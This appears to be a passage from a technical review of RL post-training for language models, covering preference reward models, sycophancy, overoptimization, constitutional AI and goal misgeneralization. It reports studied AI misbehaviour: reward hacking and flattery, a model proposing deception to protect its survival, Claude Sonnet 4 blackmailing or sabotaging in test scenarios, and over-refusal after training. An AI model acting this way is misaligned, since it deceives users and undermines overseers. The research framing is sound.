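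Reinforcement learning cannot select a behaviour that the model never produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) finds that success depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. A method that appears in 10% of attempts will appear at least once in 57% of groups of eight attempts, while one that appears in 0.1% of attempts will appear in only 0.8% of groups. Mao and colleagues saw the same limit in OLMo2. Correct rewards added only 0.4 points when applied to a very early snapshot, but 79.5 points when applied at the end of pretraining.

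Reinforcement learning can do more than select among complete answers a model can already produce. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, training with correct rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B outperform the best of 16 attempts by the original model on long calculations, apparently by getting it to combine simple steps it could already do reliably. But the reward gave partial credit for answers close to the correct one, so it carried more information than a reward that only marks answers right or wrong.

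### Changing the model before the reward

If the outcome depends mainly on the model's state before reward training, changing that state should make a failing model succeed. Rahman and colleagues tested this with the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. They trained one copy on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned each copy on 43,500 maths problems, either with full worked reasoning or with only the final solutions, and trained all four resulting versions with the same weak rewards.

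Worked reasoning made the largest difference. With it, the copies with and without extra mathematical text both learned from eight problems and from majority voting. The copy without the extra text improved only modestly, and it gained nothing when 70% of the references were wrong. The copy with the extra text did best under all three kinds of weak reward. Extra text followed by final solutions alone brought modest gains, and only when references were wrong. Worked reasoning also made the models' answers more faithful and delayed saturation.

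This experiment is the best evidence that the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from their earlier training, because it changed that training within a single model. It covers only one small model and one subject, and the worked reasoning contained almost four times as many tokens as the final solutions. The remedy also relied on strong supervision. The researchers kept only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the model had seen 43,500 correct solutions before it could learn from eight problems or from mostly wrong references. Such solutions may not exist for tasks that nobody can solve or check.

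## Reward models learned from human comparisons

A program can check a sum but not whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. For such qualities, developers ask people which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model scores each answer, and this score replaces the verifier's score in reinforcement learning. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each choice shows which answer a person preferred but not why, so the reward model may learn to score something that merely accompanied the reason.

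### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things from pairwise contests. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training lowers the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every answer to a question doesn't change them.

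*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human comparisons could teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. In one experiment, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated one-legged robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward network learned to predict the choices made so far while reinforcement learning trained the robot on the predicted rewards, and the robot's new attempts supplied the next clips. The robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported double backflips from 300 comparisons.

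The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Its reward network had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent's behaviour had moved away from the clips that people had judged.

### Two features that usually agree

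Suppose people compare pairs of answers in which one is correct and the other isn't, and exactly one opens by complimenting the user. In 90% of pairs the correct answer has the compliment. The other 10% are the conflict cases. A simple reward model scores each answer as

r = c × (1 if correct) + s × (number of compliments)

Let a be the share of ordinary pairs in which people choose the correct answer, and b the share of conflict cases in which they do. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies

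c + s = log[a/(1 − a)]

c − s = log[b/(1 − b)]

The table shows the resulting weights for three invented groups of labellers.

| Correct choices, ordinary pairs | Correct choices, conflict cases | Correct choices overall | Weight on correctness (c) | Weight on compliment (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 85% | 60% | 82.5% | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| 85% | 40% | 80.5% | 0.66 | 1.07 |

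The groups are almost equally accurate overall. The first group makes random errors, so its reward model puts no weight on compliments. The other two are swayed by compliments, and the third group's reward model gives a compliment more weight than a correct answer. Without any conflict cases, the data would determine only the sum of the two weights, c + s, and any split between them would fit equally well.

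Even with conflict cases, the split is uncertain when data are limited. Out of 1,000 comparisons, only 100 are conflict cases. If the true share of correct choices among them is 60%, the observed share could easily be from 50% to 70%. The estimated weight on the compliment would be 0.87 at 50% and 0.44 at 70%.

Perfect labellers don't entirely solve the problem either. If both weights start at zero, the first training step changes each in proportion to how consistently its feature goes with the chosen answer, which is 1 for correctness and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the compliment. With further training, the weight on correctness keeps growing, while the weight on the compliment levels off at about 1.1. Stopping early therefore leaves the compliment with a relatively large share of the total weight.

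An ordinary test might miss this, because the second group's reward model scores the correct answer higher in every pair (1.07 against 0.66). But a language model trained on its scores can add more than one compliment, and a wrong answer with two compliments scores 1.33, more than a correct answer with none. When the language model can't answer a question, it can raise its score only by adding compliments.

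### Accurate reward models that train bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in simulated robots. They used each task's true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
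|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning had successfully optimized the learned reward. In all three tasks, the unsuccessful robot scored higher on that reward than the robot trained on the true reward.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the comparison data, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The data contained no spinning at such high speeds, where even a small weight on speed was enough to outweigh everything else. When Tien and colleagues removed speed and other irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input, performance improved greatly.

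This remedy didn't work for the feeding robot, whose shortcut used a relevant measurement. In nearly all the example movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give more reward when the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth was smaller, when it should have used the distance between them. The difference becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got more reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

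Hiding a relevant measurement from the reward model also lowered the robot's success rate. In the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model couldn't observe the food, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though it couldn't observe the food, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward rather than for doing the task.

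Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor predictor of trained behaviour throughout. Some reward models that were 99.5% accurate produced worse behaviour than others that were 98.5% accurate. Adding noise to the simulated choices often left test accuracy high while performance collapsed. The held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the training data, but optimisation led the robots to move in other ways.

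The reward models in these experiments were small networks that scored robot movements, and a pretrained language model starts with much better concepts. But relative to the task's difficulty, the comparisons were cleaner and more numerous than those people can provide about open-ended conversation.

### Length, flattery and style

Reward models for language rely on similar shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four open reward models and three large language models acting as judges.

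On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models chose list-formatted answers 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so this caused little disagreement. The reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, where they differed on more than half the pairs. They chose flattering answers about as often overall as people, who chose them about 50% of the time. The language models acting as judges chose flattering answers about 75–85% of the time.

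The reward models' training data contained only mild versions of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, averaged across the five features. Training had turned a weak tendency in the data into a stronger one in the reward model, which people didn't share when they saw the feature in isolation. The rewritten pairs are artificial, though, and part of the difference may come from people noticing an exaggerated feature more easily.

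These shortcuts also overlap, which makes it hard to remove just one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for length from a reward model's scores while training a small Llama model. The Llama model's answers became shorter, but it became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

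### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy, and it often increases after RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why with a standard result about reinforcement learning. Developers usually reward high scores but penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by

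exp(β × score)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β measures optimisation pressure, and is larger when the penalty is weaker.

In the example above, each compliment was worth 0.66 points. Suppose the original model gives one compliment in 10% of its answers and none in the rest, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Training multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(0.66β), so compliments appear in about 18% of answers at β = 1, 75% at β = 5, and 99% at β = 10. The reward model's preference for compliments stays the same, but its effect on the odds grows exponentially with the pressure β.

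Shapira and colleagues show that any behaviour becomes more frequent exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(β × score) among the original model's answers, where β is the strength of the optimisation pressure. Under weak pressure, it's enough to compare average scores, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, the highest scores matter most, so rare flattering answers with very high scores can reverse the result. The effect is small when the original model almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees.

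Researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

They then optimized answers against the reward model with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. So the same reward model can make a language model more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

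The preference for agreement probably comes from the people who compare the answers. Shapira and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and others in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. They also cite OpenAI's explanation that a model's behaviour got worse in 2025 because training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief that an answer agrees with, but they haven't tested this.

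Small preferences matter most when the answers are otherwise about equally good. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that if several actions have nearly the same value, a tiny change in the reward can make the optimal behaviour jump from one to another. Rewarding the model for keeping some randomness in its choices makes the change gradual, but lowers the score somewhat.

Optimization pressure can also make behaviour common that was too rare to affect a reward model's apparent quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. The reward looks informative because the better of the two common answers scores higher, but the highest score goes to the worst answer, which appears only 2% of the time. Raising that answer from 2% to 50% requires multiplying its odds by 49, and with β = 10, a lead of 0.39 points over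 the other answers is enough to do this.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Overoptimization occurs when further training raises a reward model's score but makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and used the large one to measure true quality.

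True quality first rose and then fell, while the small reward model's score kept rising. The curves depend on d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original:

- best-of-N: true quality = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data (β no longer denotes the pressure). Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

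Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak quality, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any improvement. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked like stopping early, as it didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from that model.

Random error in the scores can't easily explain the fall. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then true quality should rise by a fraction

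Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

of any rise in the score. With equal variances, half of each gain is real and half is luck. Progress slows but never reverses. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something else is at work. A shortcut would fit, because its errors are concentrated in the answers that optimisation makes more common.

Later work found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula still fits when a language model is trained on comparisons without a separate reward model, and that smaller models rely more on length. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written criteria, true performance on a medical test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined,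 while the rewarded score climbed to 72%.

The number of comparisons limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that under simplifying assumptions the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much quality varies between answers, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of compared answers that are relevant to a new question. If p is 1% (an invented figure), 100,000 comparisons support a K of about 7.6, and a million support about 9.9. Ten times the data therefore raises the limit on quality by only 14%.

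They tested this on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, made by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. The best quality reached grew roughly as the square root of log M, even when simulated human inconsistency flipped about a third of the labels. Growth as log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form remains uncertain, but both fitted far better than growth as M or its square root. The theory assumes that choices depend only on true quality. If people also prefer compliments, more comparisons would make the estimate of that preference more precise but would not remove it.

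Optimizing an imperfect reward doesn't always make performance rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score which is always 10 points too high still ranks every answer correctly, so picking the best of N answers by that score does no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors which change the ranking of behaviours are harmless or even helpful during training, while some that preserve the ranking slow learning. A single accuracy figure can't distinguish between these kinds of error.

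### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an increase in ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward for something else. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words were still uncommon enough that the company wasn't alarmed. Their use increased much more with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

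The creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", almost 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving answers with creature words higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. A goblin metaphor is one way to be playful, so the reward was loosely tied to the intended style, and training could raise the score by adding more goblins. OpenAI doesn't say whether human comparisons shaped this reward, but the same amplification applies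 to any scorer with such a preference.

The model also began to mention goblins more often outside the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as goblin mentions increased with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The same network produces both kinds of answer, and the reward did not discourage goblin mentions elsewhere.

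Reusing the model's answers could then strengthen the habit:

1. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contained creature words.
2. The model used those words more often in its training attempts.
3. Some of these attempts became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers.
4. The model trained on them became still more likely to use the words.

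Once the rewarded words appear in training examples, a model can learn to use them by imitation, without receiving the original reward. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The evidence for this explanation is good but mostly indirect. The reward favoured the words, their use rose during training with that reward, and they turned up in the reused data. But OpenAI doesn't report repeating the training without the reward, which would measure how much of the increase the reward caused. The Nerdy instructions also encouraged playful language independently of the reward, but they can't explain why GPT-5.5, which never launched with the personality, still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

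OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause of the goblin mentions, so its developers added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

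## Training on vague principles

Unlike a human comparison, which settles one case without giving the reason, a written principle such as "do what's best for humanity" states an aim but settles hardly any cases. Developers still train language models on such principles, and the models learn a good deal from this training. Since the principles contain so little information, most of what the models learn must come from somewhere else.

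### How constitutional AI works

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to replace people's judgements of harmfulness with a model's. Developers write a list of principles, called the constitution. One early example told the model to choose the response that a wise, ethical and friendly person would be more likely to give. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe two phases. In the first, a model improves its own answers:

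1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a range of harmful requests.
2. A copy of the model criticises each answer in the light of one randomly chosen principle.
3. The first model revises the answer, and the cycle repeats with other principles.
4. Developers train a new model on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

The second phase is RLHF with an AI judge. The new model writes pairs of answers, the judge picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle, and these choices supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

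Some versions keep the judge's probabilities as well as its choices. If the judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula puts A's score log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points above B's. If the principle doesn't apply to the case and the judge gives each answer a 50% chance, both get the same score and training favours neither. The reward therefore depends entirely on cases where the judge prefers one answer, and a vague principle leaves that preference to the judge.

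### One principle against twenty

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how general a constitution could be. They worried about subtle faults that human feedback tends to miss. For example, when they asked a model trained for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, its suggestions included secrecy, force and deception.

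"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" chose five traits to discourage in a model: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. The specific constitution had twenty principles, four for each trait. The general one expressed roughly "do what's best for humanity" in nine wordings, such as asking which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. A pretrained model with 175 billion parameters judged pairs of answers under each constitution.

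Kundu and colleagues trained two reward models on the same questions and answers, so only the constitution behind the labels differed. They trained a third using the general constitution and 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. They then tested how often each model scored a harmless answer above a risky one, using about 1,000 questions for each of nine traits.

At the largest model size, the general principle did nearly as well as the specific ones on some traits and a little worse on average. Its weakest result was on self-identity, where the model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has little obvious connection to the good of humanity, so a developer who wants a model not to claim an identity has to specify that directly.

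Size mattered a great deal. They trained reward models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, and on these traits the general principle worked well only at 175 billion. All five sizes learned from the same labels, which the same large judge had produced. The smaller models probably lacked the concepts they needed to generalise from those labels. (The specific principles also worked much better at the largest size.)

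The general principle worked better than the specific ones for identifying ordinary harmfulness, on a test of 500 pairs of answers on which four crowdworkers had agreed. The large reward model trained on the general principle and the wider set of questions beat one of the same size trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained on the specific principles became less accurate on this test as they grew larger and got better at spotting the five traits.

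Kundu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train assistants, including one whose reward combined the general principle with human judgements of helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it as helpful as an assistant trained with Anthropic's usual constitution and nearly as harmless, although its reward model had not been trained on examples about ordinary harm. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival, but this is weaker evidence for the general principle because its reward model had been trained on questions about such desires and the other assistant's had not.

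Without the judgements of helpfulness, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps and tended to tell users to consult human experts. This advice poses little risk to humanity on almost any reading of the principle, so it is a reliable way to earn reward.

The general constitution was also less general than its summary. Several of its nine wordings contrast humanity's good with the AI's own interests, which refers fairly directly to the tested traits. The tests measured what models wrote about their desires, which may not predict what they would do.

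### Vagueness and error

The judge can apply "what's best for humanity" because it was pretrained on a vast amount of human writing about welfare, harm and duty. The phrase picks out a concept the judge has already learned. This makes vagueness different from error, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to the intended reading of a principle and 30% to a rival reading (invented figures). Examples on which the two readings agree leave these odds unchanged, however many there are. Labeled examples on which they conflict change the odds. If the model assigns each label an 80% chance of being right, each correct label multiplies the odds of the intended reading by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each wrong label divides them by 4. Three correct labels raise the 70% to 99%, while three wrong ones lower it to about 4%.

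A vague training signal leaves the model to interpret the concept using its pretraining prior, while a wrong signal trains it away from that prior. If the prior is good, a vague principle may teach the concept better than precise labels from people who share a mistake, but it does nothing to correct a bad prior.

Reinforcement learning can also turn a judge's uncertain interpretation into consistent behaviour in the model. Suppose the judge gives 70% to the answer that fits the intended reading. That answer scores 0.85 points higher than the other, and under the optimisation formula from the last section, with a pressure of β = 5, its odds rise by a factor of about 69. A model that initially gave both answers equally often would end up giving the favoured one about 99% of the time. For its usual constitution, Anthropic kept the judge's probabilities between 40% and 60%, because it had found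 that this produced better and more robust behaviour. If the judge gives the favoured answer 60%, the same calculation has the model giving it about 88% of the time.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Fortune (2026) described the change as a move from a simple list of principles to teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer judgement to strict rules, and explain the rules they do impose. They argue that an unexplained rule can teach the wrong lesson. If Claude always had to recommend professional help when a user discussed emotions, even when this didn't help the user, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person. Claude would then have learned an unintended concept from a precise rule.

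Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on good behaviour with training on the reasons for it. They tested models in fictional situations where a model could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. They then trained it further on different sets of examples.

| Further training | Amount (tokens) | Rate of misconduct |
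|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, model behaves well and discusses its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, the model declined to misbehave in a situation much like the test, yet this helped only a little. Declining to blackmail an engineer is compatible with many rules, including narrow ones about emails and engineers. An explanation rules out some of these rules, much as a caption describing a particular cow gives a model more information than the word "cow".

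But the explanations also added new content. Kutasov and colleagues got them by temporarily adding instructions to the prompt, and the best version told the model to be transparent, follow established norms and leave final decisions to people. Some of the improvement may come from those particular values. They also tried selecting examples with their RLHF reward model, which worked less well than checking only that the model had behaved. They think the reward model judged such situations poorly, in which case a wrong signal did worse than a sparse one.

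The advice examples differed much more from the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no further training, so the subject matter alone evidently taught the model little. The principles helped once a capable model had worked out what they implied in thousands of specific cases, which meant the training signal was no longer vague.

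The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies of the test had raised the test score without a matching improvement on the broader assessment.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misconduct to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that where this training gave no guidance, the model fell back on its pretraining prior and continued the scenario as a science fiction story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Developers can therefore change the prior that a model will later draw on when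 it applies a vague principle.

Most of these experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and the main tests covered only three kinds of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

### From good medical advice to honest code

Other researchers had found that training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour can make it misbehave elsewhere. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked whether good behaviour spreads the same way. They wrote descriptions of fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model invent difficult conversations that tested each trait in twelve fields. These conversations made up 5% of one OpenAI model's reinforcement learning. A baseline model received the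 same amount of training on standard data alone.

The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, and the improvement was statistically significant on 30. It did significantly worse on three. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When Jagadeesh and colleagues instead left out all conversations about health and science, scores on health evaluations still improved.

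Although the traits were broad, the rewards used specific criteria for what a good response to each conversation should do and avoid. When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original rewards. The breadth of the effect therefore depended on what they rewarded. But this control changed both the goal of the rewards and how precisely it was specified, so it doesn't show that "be truthful and fair" would have failed without the detailed criteria.

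Some of the gains came with extra caution. The trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. On questions that both models answered, Jagadeesh and colleagues report an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average gain was about 0.20 on the seven evaluations that measured traits from the training data and 0.06 on the other thirteen. On tests of scheming it was 0.002, so the improvement there may come largely from additional refusals, which could be the right response in such tests.

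### Whose idea of "best"

Kundu and colleagues raise the main objection to a principle like theirs, which is that it leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity. The AI's answer will depend in some complicated way on its pretraining data, and they expect it to reflect a particular culture and vary with language and era. Views common in the training text may influence the answer more than views widely held but seldom written down. Optimisation could make this worse, since by the calculation above a reading with 30% support can almost vanish from a model's behaviour.

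Developers may also be unable to foresee how a model will apply the principle. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under instructions to follow Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. When told that a deadly virus was spreading and that everyone had to stay where they were, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them.

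They then measured how much models' interpretations differ by having five open models judge whether responses in real conversations complied with rules adapted from an earlier Claude constitution. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85% of cases. This figure can make the disagreement seem larger than it is, because if each of five judges independently gave the same verdict 70% of the time, at least one would dissent in 83% of cases. The original rule was also easier to apply, because it involved choosing which of two responses showed more of this desire, not deciding whether a recipe or a piece of code showed it at all. But a 70–30 split is a lot of disagreement about a principle meant to guide training.

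One reply is that detailed rules need interpretation too. More detail leaves less room for hidden values but doesn't eliminate it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models OpenAI's long, detailed Model Spec in full and asked them whether particular responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they understood the wording differently. Zhang and colleagues had written the test requests to force a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. Models from different developers also resolved such conflicts in characteristic ways. For example, Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's tended to favour efficiency.

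Another reply is that rules fail in situations their writers did not foresee. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution that favours judgement should, in principle, handle new circumstances better. Askell and colleagues make a similar case but accept that judgement is harder to predict and evaluate, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions for cases where mistakes would be very harmful.

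Neither reply settles who should choose the values. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a member of OpenAI's alignment team, writing in a personal capacity, argues that one of the most important reasons for having rules is that people can debate them, decide on them and then all follow them, even if some disagree. On this view, a model should use its moral sense to interpret people's rules in unforeseen cases, but shouldn't make up its own rules.

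Courts have long worked with broad terms, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges. A legal rule gets much of its meaning from the cases that courts have decided under it, and those decisions limit what later judges can do. The equivalent for a vague principle would be a public set of conflict cases in which people have already chosen between readings of the principle. Without one, models might choose between those readings without anyone noticing.

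He and colleagues tried a different legal technique, telling the judge models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly or according to its purpose. This generally reduced disagreement, though only a few of the twelve instructions helped for the rule about humanity's benefit. Greater agreement makes the training signal more consistent, but the judges could all agree on a reading most people would reject.

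## Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system does well in training but competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. This can happen even when every training reward is correct, because the intended and unintended goals lead to the same behaviour in training, so the reward does not favour the intended one.

### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a platform game that rewards an agent for reaching a coin. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

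The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies in levels it had never seen, so its skills had carried over. But it had learned something like "go right", which earned the same reward as "get the coin" in every training level.

Goal misgeneralization may not show in a raw success rate. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. But an agent that only moved and jumped to the right at random did just 3.63 percentage points worse, because the coin often lay in its path.

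Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the part that chooses actions had learned to go right, and the critic had learned to associate reward with being at the wall rather than with the coin.

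Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, and doing so in more levels helped further. The training levels had always varied in terrain and enemies, but that variety did not help distinguish getting the coin from going right.

A few training examples in which a correlated cue is slightly wrong may not be enough to stop an agent from relying on it. In a maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

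The substitute goal can also be a useful step towards the intended one. In a third game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

### Following a bad guide

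In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained points for each correct visit and lost points for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow the partner.

The researchers then gave the agent a partner that always chose a bad order. The agent followed this partner too, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It could observe the points it was losing, so it had the information it needed to stop. But following had never been a mistake in training, so the agent had never had to learn when to stop.

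A correct reward affects learning only in situations that come up during training. In CoinRun, the agent would have received 10 points for getting a coin in the middle of a level, but no coin appeared there until the researchers put one there.

Conflict cases may also arise only later in a task. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, agents collected apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them during training. In 200-step games, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step games, which included stretches without monsters, solved the problem.

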